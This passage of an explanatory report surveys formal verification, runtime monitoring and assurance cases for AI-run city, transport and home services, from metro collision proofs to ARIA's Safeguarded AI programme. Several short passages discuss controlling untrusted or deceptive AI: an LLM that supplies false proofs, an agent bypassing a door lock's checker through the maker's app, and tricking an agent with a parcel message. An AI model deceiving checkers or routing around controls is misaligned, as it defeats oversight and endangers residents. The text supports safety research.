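| 11:00 | 43, 46, 58 | 49 | 45, 46, 47 | 46 |

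School A meets the limit throughout. School B exceeds it at 10:00, so the formula is false, with a margin of −1 dB.

School A passes even though one of its sensors reads 58 dB at 11:00. A city could prevent this by also limiting the maximum, as Ma and colleagues do in one of their formulas. The result also depends on the kind of average. Because decibels are logarithmic, acousticians usually average the sound energy. That would give about 53.6 dB for school A at 11:00, which violates the requirement.

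Missing readings are a more serious problem. SaSTL treats a requirement as satisfied where there is no data, so a school with no working sensor within a mile passes automatically. A city would need a separate rule to report these gaps.

The counting operator can express a rule that particulate pollution must stay moderate on at least 90% of streets. Ma and colleagues write the required share as "> 0.9", so a city where exactly 90% of streets comply obeys the English rule but violates the formula. Such mistakes are easy to make when people translate regulations into logic by hand.

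### A thousand requirements and ten thousand sensors

To find out what such a language has to express, Ma and colleagues collected 1,000 requirements from the regulations, codes and standards of more than 70 cities. One requirement bans vehicles from idling for more than a minute next to any school in New York. About 80% of the requirements named a kind of place, such as schools or parks, and 52% involved a total, an average or another combined value. Most gave no time limit, which usually means they always apply.

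STL could express 184 of the 1,000 requirements in a single formula, two earlier languages for space and time could each express 431, and SaSTL could express 950. SaSTL would probably express less than 95% of a new city's requirements, because the researchers designed it after studying these ones. They also collected only requirements that already contained numbers, so they would have left out a ban on "unreasonable" noise.

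Checking so many places takes time. New York has about 2,000 schools, and with 20 street segments around each, the idling rule alone needs 40,000 streams of data. SaSTL's monitor first finds the places that a rule concerns, then divides them among several processors. In a simulated New York with about 10,000 sensors, this reduced the time to check the school-noise rule from 2,102 seconds to 26, and the time to check five requirements from 2,679 seconds to 101. These times are short enough for a rule about noise over half an hour, but too long for a signal conflict that is holding up an ambulance.

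The researchers also ran the monitor on recorded data from 118 locations in Chicago, checking 80 requirements every three hours. The original method took about two hours per check, so an official might have learned of a violation five hours after it happened. The faster method took 30 minutes.

The monitor ran with CityResolver for 30 days in the simulated New York. Compared with a city without a monitor, average noise fell from 73 to 41 dB, and the average pedestrian wait fell from 190 to 61 seconds. Emergency vehicles waited 11.9 seconds instead of 20.3, which is still above the ten-second limit in the CityGuard tests. These figures combine the effects of monitoring and conflict resolution, so they don't show how much SaSTL contributed.

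### Checking a forecast

Like ProbGuard, predictive monitoring warns before a violation, but it covers a whole city. It checks a forecast instead of current readings, which gives the city time to redirect traffic or issue a warning. Because forecasts are uncertain, Ma, Stankovic and colleagues use a neural network that predicts a range of values for each future moment (*Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). A requirement is strongly satisfied if every sequence of values within the ranges meets it, and weakly satisfied if at least one does.

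Suppose an air-quality index must stay below 50 for two hours. At a confidence level of 95%, the network predicts 34 to 46 for the first hour and 38 to 54 for the second. The requirement is only weakly satisfied, because the index might reach 54. A lower confidence level gives narrower ranges. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the top of the second range drops to 50 at about 67%, so below that level the requirement is strongly satisfied.

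The 67% figure comes from the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong, so it isn't the chance that the air will stay clean. Under the paper's definition, the ranges also shrink as the network generates more sample forecasts, so they show how precisely the network's average forecast is known, not how much the air quality may vary. The method is fast. In a simulated city with 390 requirements, it checked 130,000 forecasts in 281 seconds.

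The city can get a stronger guarantee by comparing past forecasts with what happened. This technique, called conformal prediction, works with any forecaster, although a poor one needs a wider safety margin. Suppose the city has forecasts and outcomes for 99 days that the network didn't learn from. It sorts the 99 errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. If tomorrow is drawn from the same distribution as those days, the error will stay within the margin with a probability of at least 90%.

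But the city may change, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* by assuming a limit ε on how far the new conditions differ from the old. One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If ε is 0.05, the 90% guarantee falls to 85% at worst, and the city can restore the 90% guarantee by using the 95th smallest error as its margin. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated drones. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly in advance. A wildfire or a new motorway could change a city's air by more than the assumed limit, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

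*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for logical rules learned from data. Its method uses a small amount of new data to estimate how conditions have changed, and gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new data. This avoids guessing ε, but the new data become available only after the change has begun.

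Engineers can also force a forecast to obey known rules, using a network that Ma and colleagues describe called STLnet. One such rule is that if ten cars pass a junction on a one-way street, at least ten must pass the next junction within five minutes. STLnet guarantees only that the forecast follows the rule. If a lorry has blocked the street, following the rule will make the forecast wrong.

### From simulation to a working city

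The results for these city monitors come from simulations and recorded data. In 2021, Ma and colleagues were working with partners to deploy the SaSTL tool in Newark, New Jersey. A live trial there could test assumptions built into a simulation, such as that drivers follow a diversion and that officials act on a warning in time.

An LLM agent that manages traffic signals or energy use could submit requests to CityGuard like any other service. But the services in the simulations followed fixed rules. The congestion service, for example, changes a signal when waiting vehicles fill more than half of a lane's capacity, so a simulator can predict its next action. An LLM agent might respond to a refusal with a request that the simulation didn't include. CityGuard could still check that request when it arrived, but its earlier prediction of the city's future would be out of date.

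## Proving outcomes against a model of the world

CityGuard tests requests in a simulator before granting them, but each simulation follows only one possible future. A more ambitious goal is to prove outcomes for every future that a model of the world allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) seeks such guarantees for AI systems whose failures could do as much harm as those of aircraft or nuclear plants. It argues that tests can't give enough confidence, because people will use these systems in conditions that the tests didn't include.

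The Guaranteed Safe AI framework requires a world model that covers the AI system's effects on its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a certificate, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in that world model. Without a world model, an engineer can prove only how an agent responds to its inputs, for example that it never sets a thermostat below 16°C. To try to prove that the room never gets colder than 16°C, the engineer needs a model of how the room gains and loses heat.

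The certificate may put an upper limit on the probability of a violation, such as 1 in 10,000 per winter, instead of ruling one out entirely. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation. They also want the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, to include outcomes that can't happen rather than omit any that can.

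### Keeping a room between 16 and 26°C

A heated room is simple enough to work through by hand. Let T be its temperature in °C, T_out the temperature outdoors, and u the state of the heater, which is 1 when on and 0 when off. With time in hours, the world model is

dT/dt = 5u − 0.1(T − T_out)

The heater warms the room by 5°C an hour, and each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors. The specification is G(16 ≤ T ≤ 26), meaning that the room temperature T always stays between 16°C and 26°C. Every half-hour, the controller reads a thermometer and switches the heater on if the reading is below 20°C and off otherwise.

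The proof needs six assumptions:

- **A1:** The room starts between 16 and 26°C.
- **A2:** The temperature outdoors stays between −10 and 16°C.
- **A3:** The heater always delivers its 5°C an hour when on, and nothing when off.
- **A4:** Heat escapes at the stated rate, so the windows are shut, and sunshine, cooking and people add no heat.
- **A5:** The thermometer is accurate to within 0.5°C.
- **A6:** The controller runs on time, and the heater obeys it at once.

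The first step is to bound the heat loss. While the room is between 16 and 26°C, the loss is smallest when it is 16°C both indoors and outdoors, which gives zero. It is largest at 26°C indoors and −10°C outdoors, which gives 0.1 × 36 = 3.6°C an hour (A2, A4). The controller then leaves two cases:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature at the reading (A5) | Below 20.5°C | At least 19.5°C |
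| Change per hour (A3) | Between +1.4 and +5°C | Between −3.6 and 0°C |
| Change by the next reading (A6) | Rises by at most 2.5°C | Falls by at most 1.8°C |
| Limit reached | Below 23°C | At least 17.7°C |

With the heater on, the room can't get colder, and it stays below 23°C. With the heater off, it can't get warmer, and it stays at or above 17.7°C. A room that begins a half-hour between 16 and 26°C (A1) therefore stays in that range until the next reading, when the same argument applies. The range is an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. States A, B and C in the kitchen example also formed an invariant, but a computer could list them. The room has infinitely many possible temperatures, so the argument covers them all with two cases, heater on and heater off.

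If someone leaves a window open on a −10°C night, assumption A4 is false. If the open window triples the rate of heat loss, the room cools towards −10 + 5/0.3, or about 6.7°C, even with the heater running continuously.

Predicting when residents will open windows is difficult, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing a range of behaviour in the model and requiring the specification to hold for all of it. If the model lets the window be open at any time and for any duration, the verifier returns the cold night as a counterexample. The designer can then look for a controller that handles this case. With a temperature reading every 15 minutes, a heater that adds 8°C an hour would keep the room above 16°C even with the window open all night.

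Other assumptions can still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 180-day heating season has 8,640 half-hour steps. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the room stays within its limits all season with probability at least 0.99999⁸⁶⁴⁰, or about 92%. The weak point is ε, which somebody has to estimate from experience with real rooms.

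A runtime monitor can detect some of these failures. If the heater has been on for an hour, the model implies that the room has warmed by at least 1.4°C. Even with the worst thermometer errors, the reading must have risen by at least 0.4°C. If it hasn't, an assumption is false, and a backup system should take over, which could be a second heater with its own thermostat. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that simply switching off the main controller may be unsafe, as it would be on a freezing night.

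### Why an untrusted agent can supply the proof

Finding a proof is often much harder than checking it. In *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, Sabatier and Burdy (2013) use a well-known puzzle to show how short a proof can be. The task is to cover a chessboard with dominoes after removing its bottom-left and top-right squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but a short argument shows that none can work. Each domino covers one black and one white square, and both missing squares are black, which leaves 30 black squares and 32 white ones. Anyone can check this argument once somebody has thought of counting the colours.

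In the same way, an LLM could write a heating controller and supply the temperature range and the proof with it. Suppose it claims that the controller above keeps the room between 19 and 21°C. A checker would find that the heater may come on at almost 20.5°C and bring the room above 22°C by the next reading, so it would reject the claim whether the LLM had made a mistake or was trying to deceive. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they need to understand only that code and not the proof.

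The temperature range is a simple example of a certificate for a physical system. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes using AI to find certificates for more complex systems, including power grids controlled by neural networks. A classic type is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding one shows that the system stays stable. Engineers may be unable to write one for a complicated controller, but they can train a neural network to produce a candidate and then check it. Ammann expects the check to take far less work than the search.

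In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to use this difference to control AI that is more capable than people. They write that such a system, however intelligent it becomes, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". They propose extending proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Secure hardware would refuse to run a program without a valid proof, and devices would check each request against a formal specification before acting.

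A front-door lock built this way would contain its own checker, so an agent couldn't avoid the check by sending its command through the lock maker's app, as it could if the checker ran on a home hub. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Most of the powerful software built this way therefore wouldn't consist of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require this rewriting, since their verifier can check an agent's output however the agent produced it.

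People still have to write or audit the specification and the world model. An LLM free to choose its own assumptions could prove that a weak heater is adequate by assuming that the outdoor temperature never falls below freezing. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the British programme develops tools to help people examine them.

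The framework is much less developed for services that deal closely with people. Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots among their eight example uses. The robot would clean, fetch things and adapt to a person's needs while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model would cover different home layouts and tasks. Their outline is a few lines long and has no equations for the person or the home. Critics doubt that an adequate model is possible.

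### Automatic trains on Paris Métro line 14

The closest working precedent in a city is automatic train control. RATP, the Paris transport operator, began using formal methods after it became concerned about the safety software for an earlier system, which had more than 60,000 lines of code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that engineers wrote a formal model of the finished code and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which they corrected before the system carried passengers in 1989.

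Line 14 opened in 1998 with trains that run without staff on board. Engineers used the B method to prove its safety-critical software correct as they wrote it. They began with an abstract model of what the software must do, such as never letting a train pass the limit set for it. They then replaced the model step by step with more detailed versions, until a program could translate the last one into Ada, an ordinary programming language. At each step, a tool called Atelier B produced "proof obligations", statements that must be true for the new version to keep the properties of the old one.

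The finished software had 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reports that 8.1% of the proofs needed human help and that this took 7.1 person-months. That is about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 15 per working day. The whole job took much longer, because the 7.1 person-months exclude writing the models, which ran to more than 110,000 lines. The engineers also left out functions that didn't affect safety.

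The reported service record is excellent. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (2010) quotes a statement that "not a single malfunction has been noted" since the line opened. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) describes more than 25 years of reliability. But ClearSy sells Atelier B, and neither source includes an incident log. We also can't tell from a clean record how much is due to the proof and how much to the tests, hardware and operating rules. The 20 scenarios in the earlier system are more direct evidence, because they are specific dangers that the formal model revealed and the system's developers had missed.

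Engineers have since used the B method for a shuttle at Roissy airport and for other metro lines, including São Paulo's line 4 and Barcelona's line 9. These proofs show that software meets its specification. Showing that trains can't collide also requires a model of brakes, track, signals and drivers.

### Proving that trains don't collide in New York

ClearSy built such a model for New York's line 7 (the Flushing line), where the transit authority was installing a new control system made by Thales. The system drives the trains automatically, but a driver stays on board. ClearSy says it proved that trains don't collide, derail on an unlocked switch, or exceed the speed limit.

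The collision proof uses protection zones. At every moment, each train's zone is a stretch of track that contains the whole train, no other obstacle and only locked switches. The train can always stop inside its zone using its own brakes. The zones never overlap, so the trains cannot collide.

Most of the work is showing that a train can always stop in time. Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second, and its emergency brakes take two seconds to act, then slow it by at least 0.8 m/s². On level track it needs 20 × 2 + 20²/(2 × 0.8) = 290 metres to stop. If its computed position may be off by 5 metres, it must start braking at least 295 metres before the end of its zone. A 4% downhill slope roughly halves the braking effect, which increases the distance to about 545 metres. Sabatier and Burdy also had to allow for wet or slippery rails, the motor briefly continuing to push after the brake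 command, and the unknown weight of the passengers.

They wrote everything that the proof relied on in a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which they regard as the project's main product. It names the experts who can confirm each assumption. Some examples show what could go wrong if one were false:

| Assumption | Possible result if it is false |
|---|---|
| The two wheels that measure speed never slip at the same time | The computer has the wrong position for the train |
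| The brakes always achieve a guaranteed minimum force | The train runs past the end of its zone |
| The interlocking, the system that operates switches and signals, keeps the required switches locked | The train derails |
| The driver of a manually driven train stops within a set time and distance of seeing a red signal | The train enters track that isn't reserved for it |

Writing the assumptions down precisely can reveal that one is slightly wrong. In an example from Sabatier and Burdy, a controller cancels a train's route, so a signal turns red and the switch beyond it unlocks after a delay. One assumption is that the track starts to detect a train at the point where its driver can no longer see the signal. On real track there can be a short gap between the two. The driver of a train standing in that gap can't see the red signal and may move off, while the system, which hasn't detected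 a train beyond the signal, unlocks the switch ahead.

The project lasted from November 2010 to December 2012 and took several person-years. About half the effort went into working out with the designers, in ordinary language, why the system was safe. A third went into the B models and proofs, and a sixth into writing and checking the documents. The formal stage still exposed a case that nobody had considered, where a train rolling backwards before braking could make the calculation of its stopping distance wrong. Nobody had checked whether the slopes on the line ruled this out, though they probably did.

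ClearSy then adapted the models to cover any supplier's equipment that met New York's standard for connecting the parts of such a system. This took less than half as much work. The result is useful for a city that buys from several companies, although each supplier still has to show that its own equipment has the properties the proof requires.

The line 7 proof didn't cover the program code, the track map stored in the computers or the interlocking's wiring, so an error in any of them could still cause an accident. Sabatier and Burdy reported their results before the new system entered service, so they had no operating record like line 14's to cite.

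### Why a metro is easier than a street or a home

Train control depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as position, speed and braking force. The operator can also make many of the model's assumptions true by keeping the public off the track, testing the brakes and training the drivers.

| | Metro line | City street | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Trains follow fixed track | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians cross paths | People, pets and robots share rooms |
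| Control | One operator sets the rules | Drivers and separate services make their own decisions | Residents and several device makers can change things |
| Response to a fault | Stop the trains | Stopping a vehicle may cause another collision | Switching off suits an oven but not heating in winter |
| Changes | Engineers can recheck them before use | Roadworks and accidents change the layout at short notice | A resident can add a device in minutes |

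The three properties proved for line 7 don't require the trains to run. ClearSy generally leaves punctuality and capacity to tests and simulation, because they depend on particular situations. A care service can cause harm by failing to act, so its supplier couldn't leave so much out of the proof. Even on the metro, the proof covers only some dangers to passengers. Sabatier and Burdy name fire, electrocution, smoke and assault as other ways people could be hurt.

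Some home services, like a metro, are easier to model than personal care. Heating, for example, has few quantities to model, and a supplier can measure how fast a room cools. A robot that helps someone out of bed would need a model of a frail person's balance, pain and intentions.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The main public attempt to extend these methods to advanced AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in a critical setting only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. In April 2025, ARIA was still planning demonstrations in areas such as energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare (ARIA, 2025).

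ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled an £18 million award for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for building models and checking proofs.

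ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chatbot. By the time of this change, developers had already made high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who took over as director while Dalrymple became technical adviser, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

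Energy and transport are still listed as possible later uses, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. Power grids and water systems may benefit sooner in a more limited way. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect their internet connections. A proof could show that the firewall blocks unauthorised messages, but not that an AI system running the grid makes safe decisions.

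The current cybersecurity call from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* offers funding to teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA hasn't yet named the winners of an earlier call that closed on 1 July 2026.

The first-round projects on physical systems will run to completion. In the project ARIA highlights, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. ARIA's account of the programme includes no completed demonstration in energy or transport, and no AI system that controls a city service under a guarantee of this kind.

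## The case for relying mainly on tests and safety arguments

The lack of a finished demonstration would not surprise critics of Guaranteed Safe AI. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that engineers should not expect strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world any time soon. He expects formal verification to keep finding faults in software and simplified models, as it does now. Critics like him want suppliers to spend most of their effort on tests, monitoring and a careful account of what could go wrong, but still use proofs for the parts of a system that suit proof.

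### Proofs about symbols and a landing on Mars

A proof derives conclusions from the rules of a formal system, and Dickson first argues that the physical world is not such a system. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers had checked part of its electronics with a verification tool called PropCheck. Dickson describes the result as a guarantee against failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. The guarantee didn't cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

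The actual proof was even narrower. In *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, Hupcey and Campbell report that the engineers used PropCheck on the electronics of the navigation system, which compared live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. (Campbell works for Siemens, which sells PropCheck.) The engineers also used simulation, which can't reach every state of such a design. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) adds that the landing site's hazards led to rigorous tests of the vision system on Earth. The landing therefore relied on the mixture of evidence that the critics recommend.

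Supporters of formal methods accept the distinction between symbols and the world. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* states that a proof connects a program to its specification, but not the specification to the world. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that these limits make a proof meaningful as evidence because anyone can inspect them.

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI add in a published response that a model can be inexact and still true. For example, the heating proof assumed only that the room loses between 0 and 3.6°C an hour, which can hold on every night of a winter. Some critics ask why a system with a guarantee would also need a runtime monitor. It needs one because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks whether they are met.

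Dickson expects that we will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Omohundro answers that bridge engineers work from precise rules, detailed equations and tables of material properties, and that many bridges have lasted for hundreds of years. Another participant objects that the design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit the gaps between them. This objection matters more for a door lock than for a heating controller, which has to cope with the weather rather than with burglars looking for gaps.

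### Viruses, bodies and radiators

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful, he says, someone would have to predict what a new virus would do to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's initial state, and a multi-year Google project mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

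Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark proposed something much simpler, a machine that refuses to make any sequence not on a list that experts have approved as safe. The proof would cover the refusal and not the biology, just as a proof about the courier's door code doesn't have to predict what the courier will do inside. He argues that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design theirs to be easy to verify. The metro does this by keeping the public off the track, and a heating supplier could do it by choosing a heater with a fixed output.

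The argument about initial data hardly applies to the heating or train service. The heating proof assumed only that the room starts between 16 and 26°C, and the train proof requires each train's position to within a known error. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed is a harder case, because nobody can state a useful range for that person's next movement.

In their response, the supporters largely concede this. They recommend the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what one individual does. By that standard, the approach suits heating but not a conversational care agent.

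Dickson expects AI to speed up proofs but to supply the missing models too late to help. The available figures fit this so far. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI also had to write the program, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean. These results cover only code, so they don't show whether AI can model a kitchen or its occupants.

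Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, and this objection does apply to ordinary home devices. The supporters propose cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help with a substituted program but not with a badly fitted sensor.

### Whether any physical system has such a guarantee

Dickson claims that no engineered system has a formal guarantee of the kind these researchers want. New York's line 7 is a partial counterexample, because its proof covers a physical outcome, that trains do not collide, and has no time limit. Researchers have also proved properties of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions, assuming that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

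Both proofs depend on assumptions that could fail, and neither concerns an AI system that learns or reasons in English. Dickson's claim is therefore correct if a guarantee means a practically zero failure rate for complex AI in the physical world, but too broad if a proof under stated and tested assumptions counts as one.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson replies that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous virus is little comfort, especially when someone is trying to produce one. But for a heating system, a sound limit of one failure in 10,000 winters would be very useful.

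### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds makes a different criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software by trying random inputs against properties that should always hold. He says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he objects to Guaranteed Safe AI because a supplier who has proved something about a world model must still convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather the supplier spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could cause harm and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

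The proof that the heated room will stay above 16°C assumes that the windows are shut, the heater works and the thermometer is accurate, so engineers still have to check all three. An engineer who listed the ways a resident could end up in a freezing room would probably have found them without the proof.

The supporters reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach puts those assumptions in writing. The line 7 project gives each side some support. About half the work was plain-language safety analysis, close to what Hatfield-Dodds recommends, but only the formal stage exposed the case of the train rolling backwards.

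Omohundro claims that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of it exists, and that a complex system designed without one is unlikely to be safe. He says critics get this backwards when they take him to mean that formal methods can secure any safety property one might want. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds wherever a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. But a house may be safe because of facts that nobody has written down as axioms, such as a neighbour who calls every morning.

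The two sides have agreed on one practical test. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. In the discussion below their essay, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't happen. To win, the other side needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Credible expert attempts to pick the lock must then fail by the end of 2027. The person who took the bet, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started.

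### An assurance case for a care robot

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and that developers should combine experiments with proofs according to what works. An assurance case is the usual way to do this. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the aim as justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended context. Zou distinguishes this from prediction. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer has to work out what the vehicle will do when visibility worsens.

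Zou works at the University of York, which has published two methods for building safety arguments. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to its use in the finished product. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. Developers using SACE define the conditions the system will operate in and show that it stays safe if it leaves them.

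Take a hypothetical robot that carries things, gives medicine reminders and can open the front door. The top claim might be that it is acceptably safe in a single-storey flat for an adult who can walk unaided. The supplier then divides this into smaller claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot won't injure the resident by driving into them | Proof that it slows down whenever its sensors detect a person nearby; impact tests with a dummy | The sensors may miss someone lying on the floor |
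| The resident gets every medicine reminder | Model check of the decision rules; 2,000 reminders in trial homes, of which six failed | Everyone in the trial had good hearing |
| The robot's LLM can't let a stranger in | Proof of the check on unlock commands; attempts by hired testers to get round it | The lock maker's app doesn't use the check |
| If the robot breaks down, a carer knows within ten minutes | Tests with the power and network cut; service records from 30 homes | A long power cut may also disable the alarm |

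The supplier must also argue that these four claims are enough. That depends on whether someone has thought of all the serious hazards, including burns from a spilled drink. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts structured expert judgement as evidence if the experts are diverse and explain their reasoning and uncertainty. Its criterion for a proof is whether the verified model matches the system that was built.

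The supplier should act on the doubts stated in its safety argument. Until the sensors improve, it could exclude people who often fall, and it could agree in advance how many missed reminders would make it withdraw the robot. A proof alone would give the supplier no reason to check the residents' hearing. For LLM agents, Dantas and colleagues found no verification approach that is sound, complete and scalable and also preserves the meaning of the request and the agent's usefulness, so a supplier would still need other evidence.

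### Three million hours without a failure

The main weakness of this approach is that tests can't show that rare failures are absent. Suppose the supplier wants to show that the robot causes an injury less than once in a million hours. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when the rate is one in a million:

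e^(−T/1,000,000) ≤ 0.05

T ≥ 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 million hours

One robot would take 342 years to collect 3 million hours of operation without an injury. A thousand robots would take 125 days, but a single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The hours also have to come from the same software, running in representative homes. A supplier that updates its software every month, and restarts the count each time, would need about 4,100 robots to finish before the next update. Thirty robots running for six months without an injury provide 131,400 hours, which supports a claim of no more than about one injury per robot every five years.

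Simulation can supply more hours of testing, but the result then depends on a model of the home, which is also the critics' objection to proofs.

Dividing the claim into parts helps more. Suppose the robot encounters a person lying on the floor about once in 1,000 hours. If its sensors detect the person in 3,000 staged falls without a miss, the supplier can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 1,000. Together, these rates imply less than one missed person per million hours, if the staged falls resemble real ones and the proof that the robot slows down is valid.

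None of these calculations accounts for an attacker. As Omohundro points out, test statistics apply when real use resembles the tests, but an attacker searches for the unusual input that the testers left out. A million ordinary deliveries are weak evidence that nobody can trick the agent into opening the door with a message on a parcel.

### Arguments that persuade without being sound

An assurance case can also be convincing but wrong. Tegmark contrasts his aim with proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge". The people who write an assurance case usually work for the supplier and know the conclusion before they start, so they may collect only evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review found that its safety case had misjudged the fire hazard, partly because the people responsible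 assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

LLMs may make this worse, because they can write a fluent assurance case in minutes. *Accountable partial understanding* accepts AI help with formal evidence as long as people can inspect the result independently. A short program can reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but no program can reliably reject an assurance case that leaves out a hazard. The supplier therefore needs reviewers who know how people live with such robots and who gain nothing from approving them.

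## Whether the model matches the home, the city and the running software

Reviewers of a care robot, with or without a proof, have to ask whether the formal model or the safety argument describes the real robot and the flat it works in. A model can be wrong about the physical surroundings, what the sensors report, or the software and hardware that run the service. Dickson argues that the physical world is too complex to model. Studies of home automations and verified programs show in more detail where models fail, and engineers can detect some of these failures while the service is running.

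### A vacuum cleaner that unlocks the front door

Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe an apartment with three automation rules:

1. The robot vacuum cleans the apartment on a regular schedule.
2. When the motion sensor in the entrance detects movement, the hub sets a presence flag, which means that somebody is home.
3. When the presence flag comes on during the day, the hub unlocks the front door.

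Suppose the household requires the door to stay locked whenever nobody is home. A checker that reads only the rules needs an assumption about what sets off the motion sensor. If, in its model, only people can do so, the proof is short. With nobody home, nothing sets off the sensor, so the flag stays off, rule 3 never runs and the locked door stays locked.

That proof is valid, but the vacuum drives through the entrance on its round. Adding this one fact to the model produces a counterexample:

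| Event | Motion sensor | Presence flag | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last resident has left | quiet | off | locked |
| The vacuum reaches the entrance | movement | off | locked |
| Rule 2 runs | movement | on | locked |
| Rule 3 runs | movement | on | unlocked |

A more cautious checker could let the sensor fire at any moment, as Dixon and colleagues did for the Robot House. It would find this violation, but it would also report it in an apartment with no vacuum, where nothing could set off the sensor.

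SHACR stores physical facts of this kind in a graph that links each device's functions to what they affect. For example, the graph links "vacuum running" to "entrance sensor detects movement", a connection that isn't written in any rule. An LLM receives the graph for one apartment, looks for conflicts and proposes repairs, which a resident has to approve.

Marghalani and colleagues tested this on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. They took the rules from public collections and adapted them where necessary, and 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

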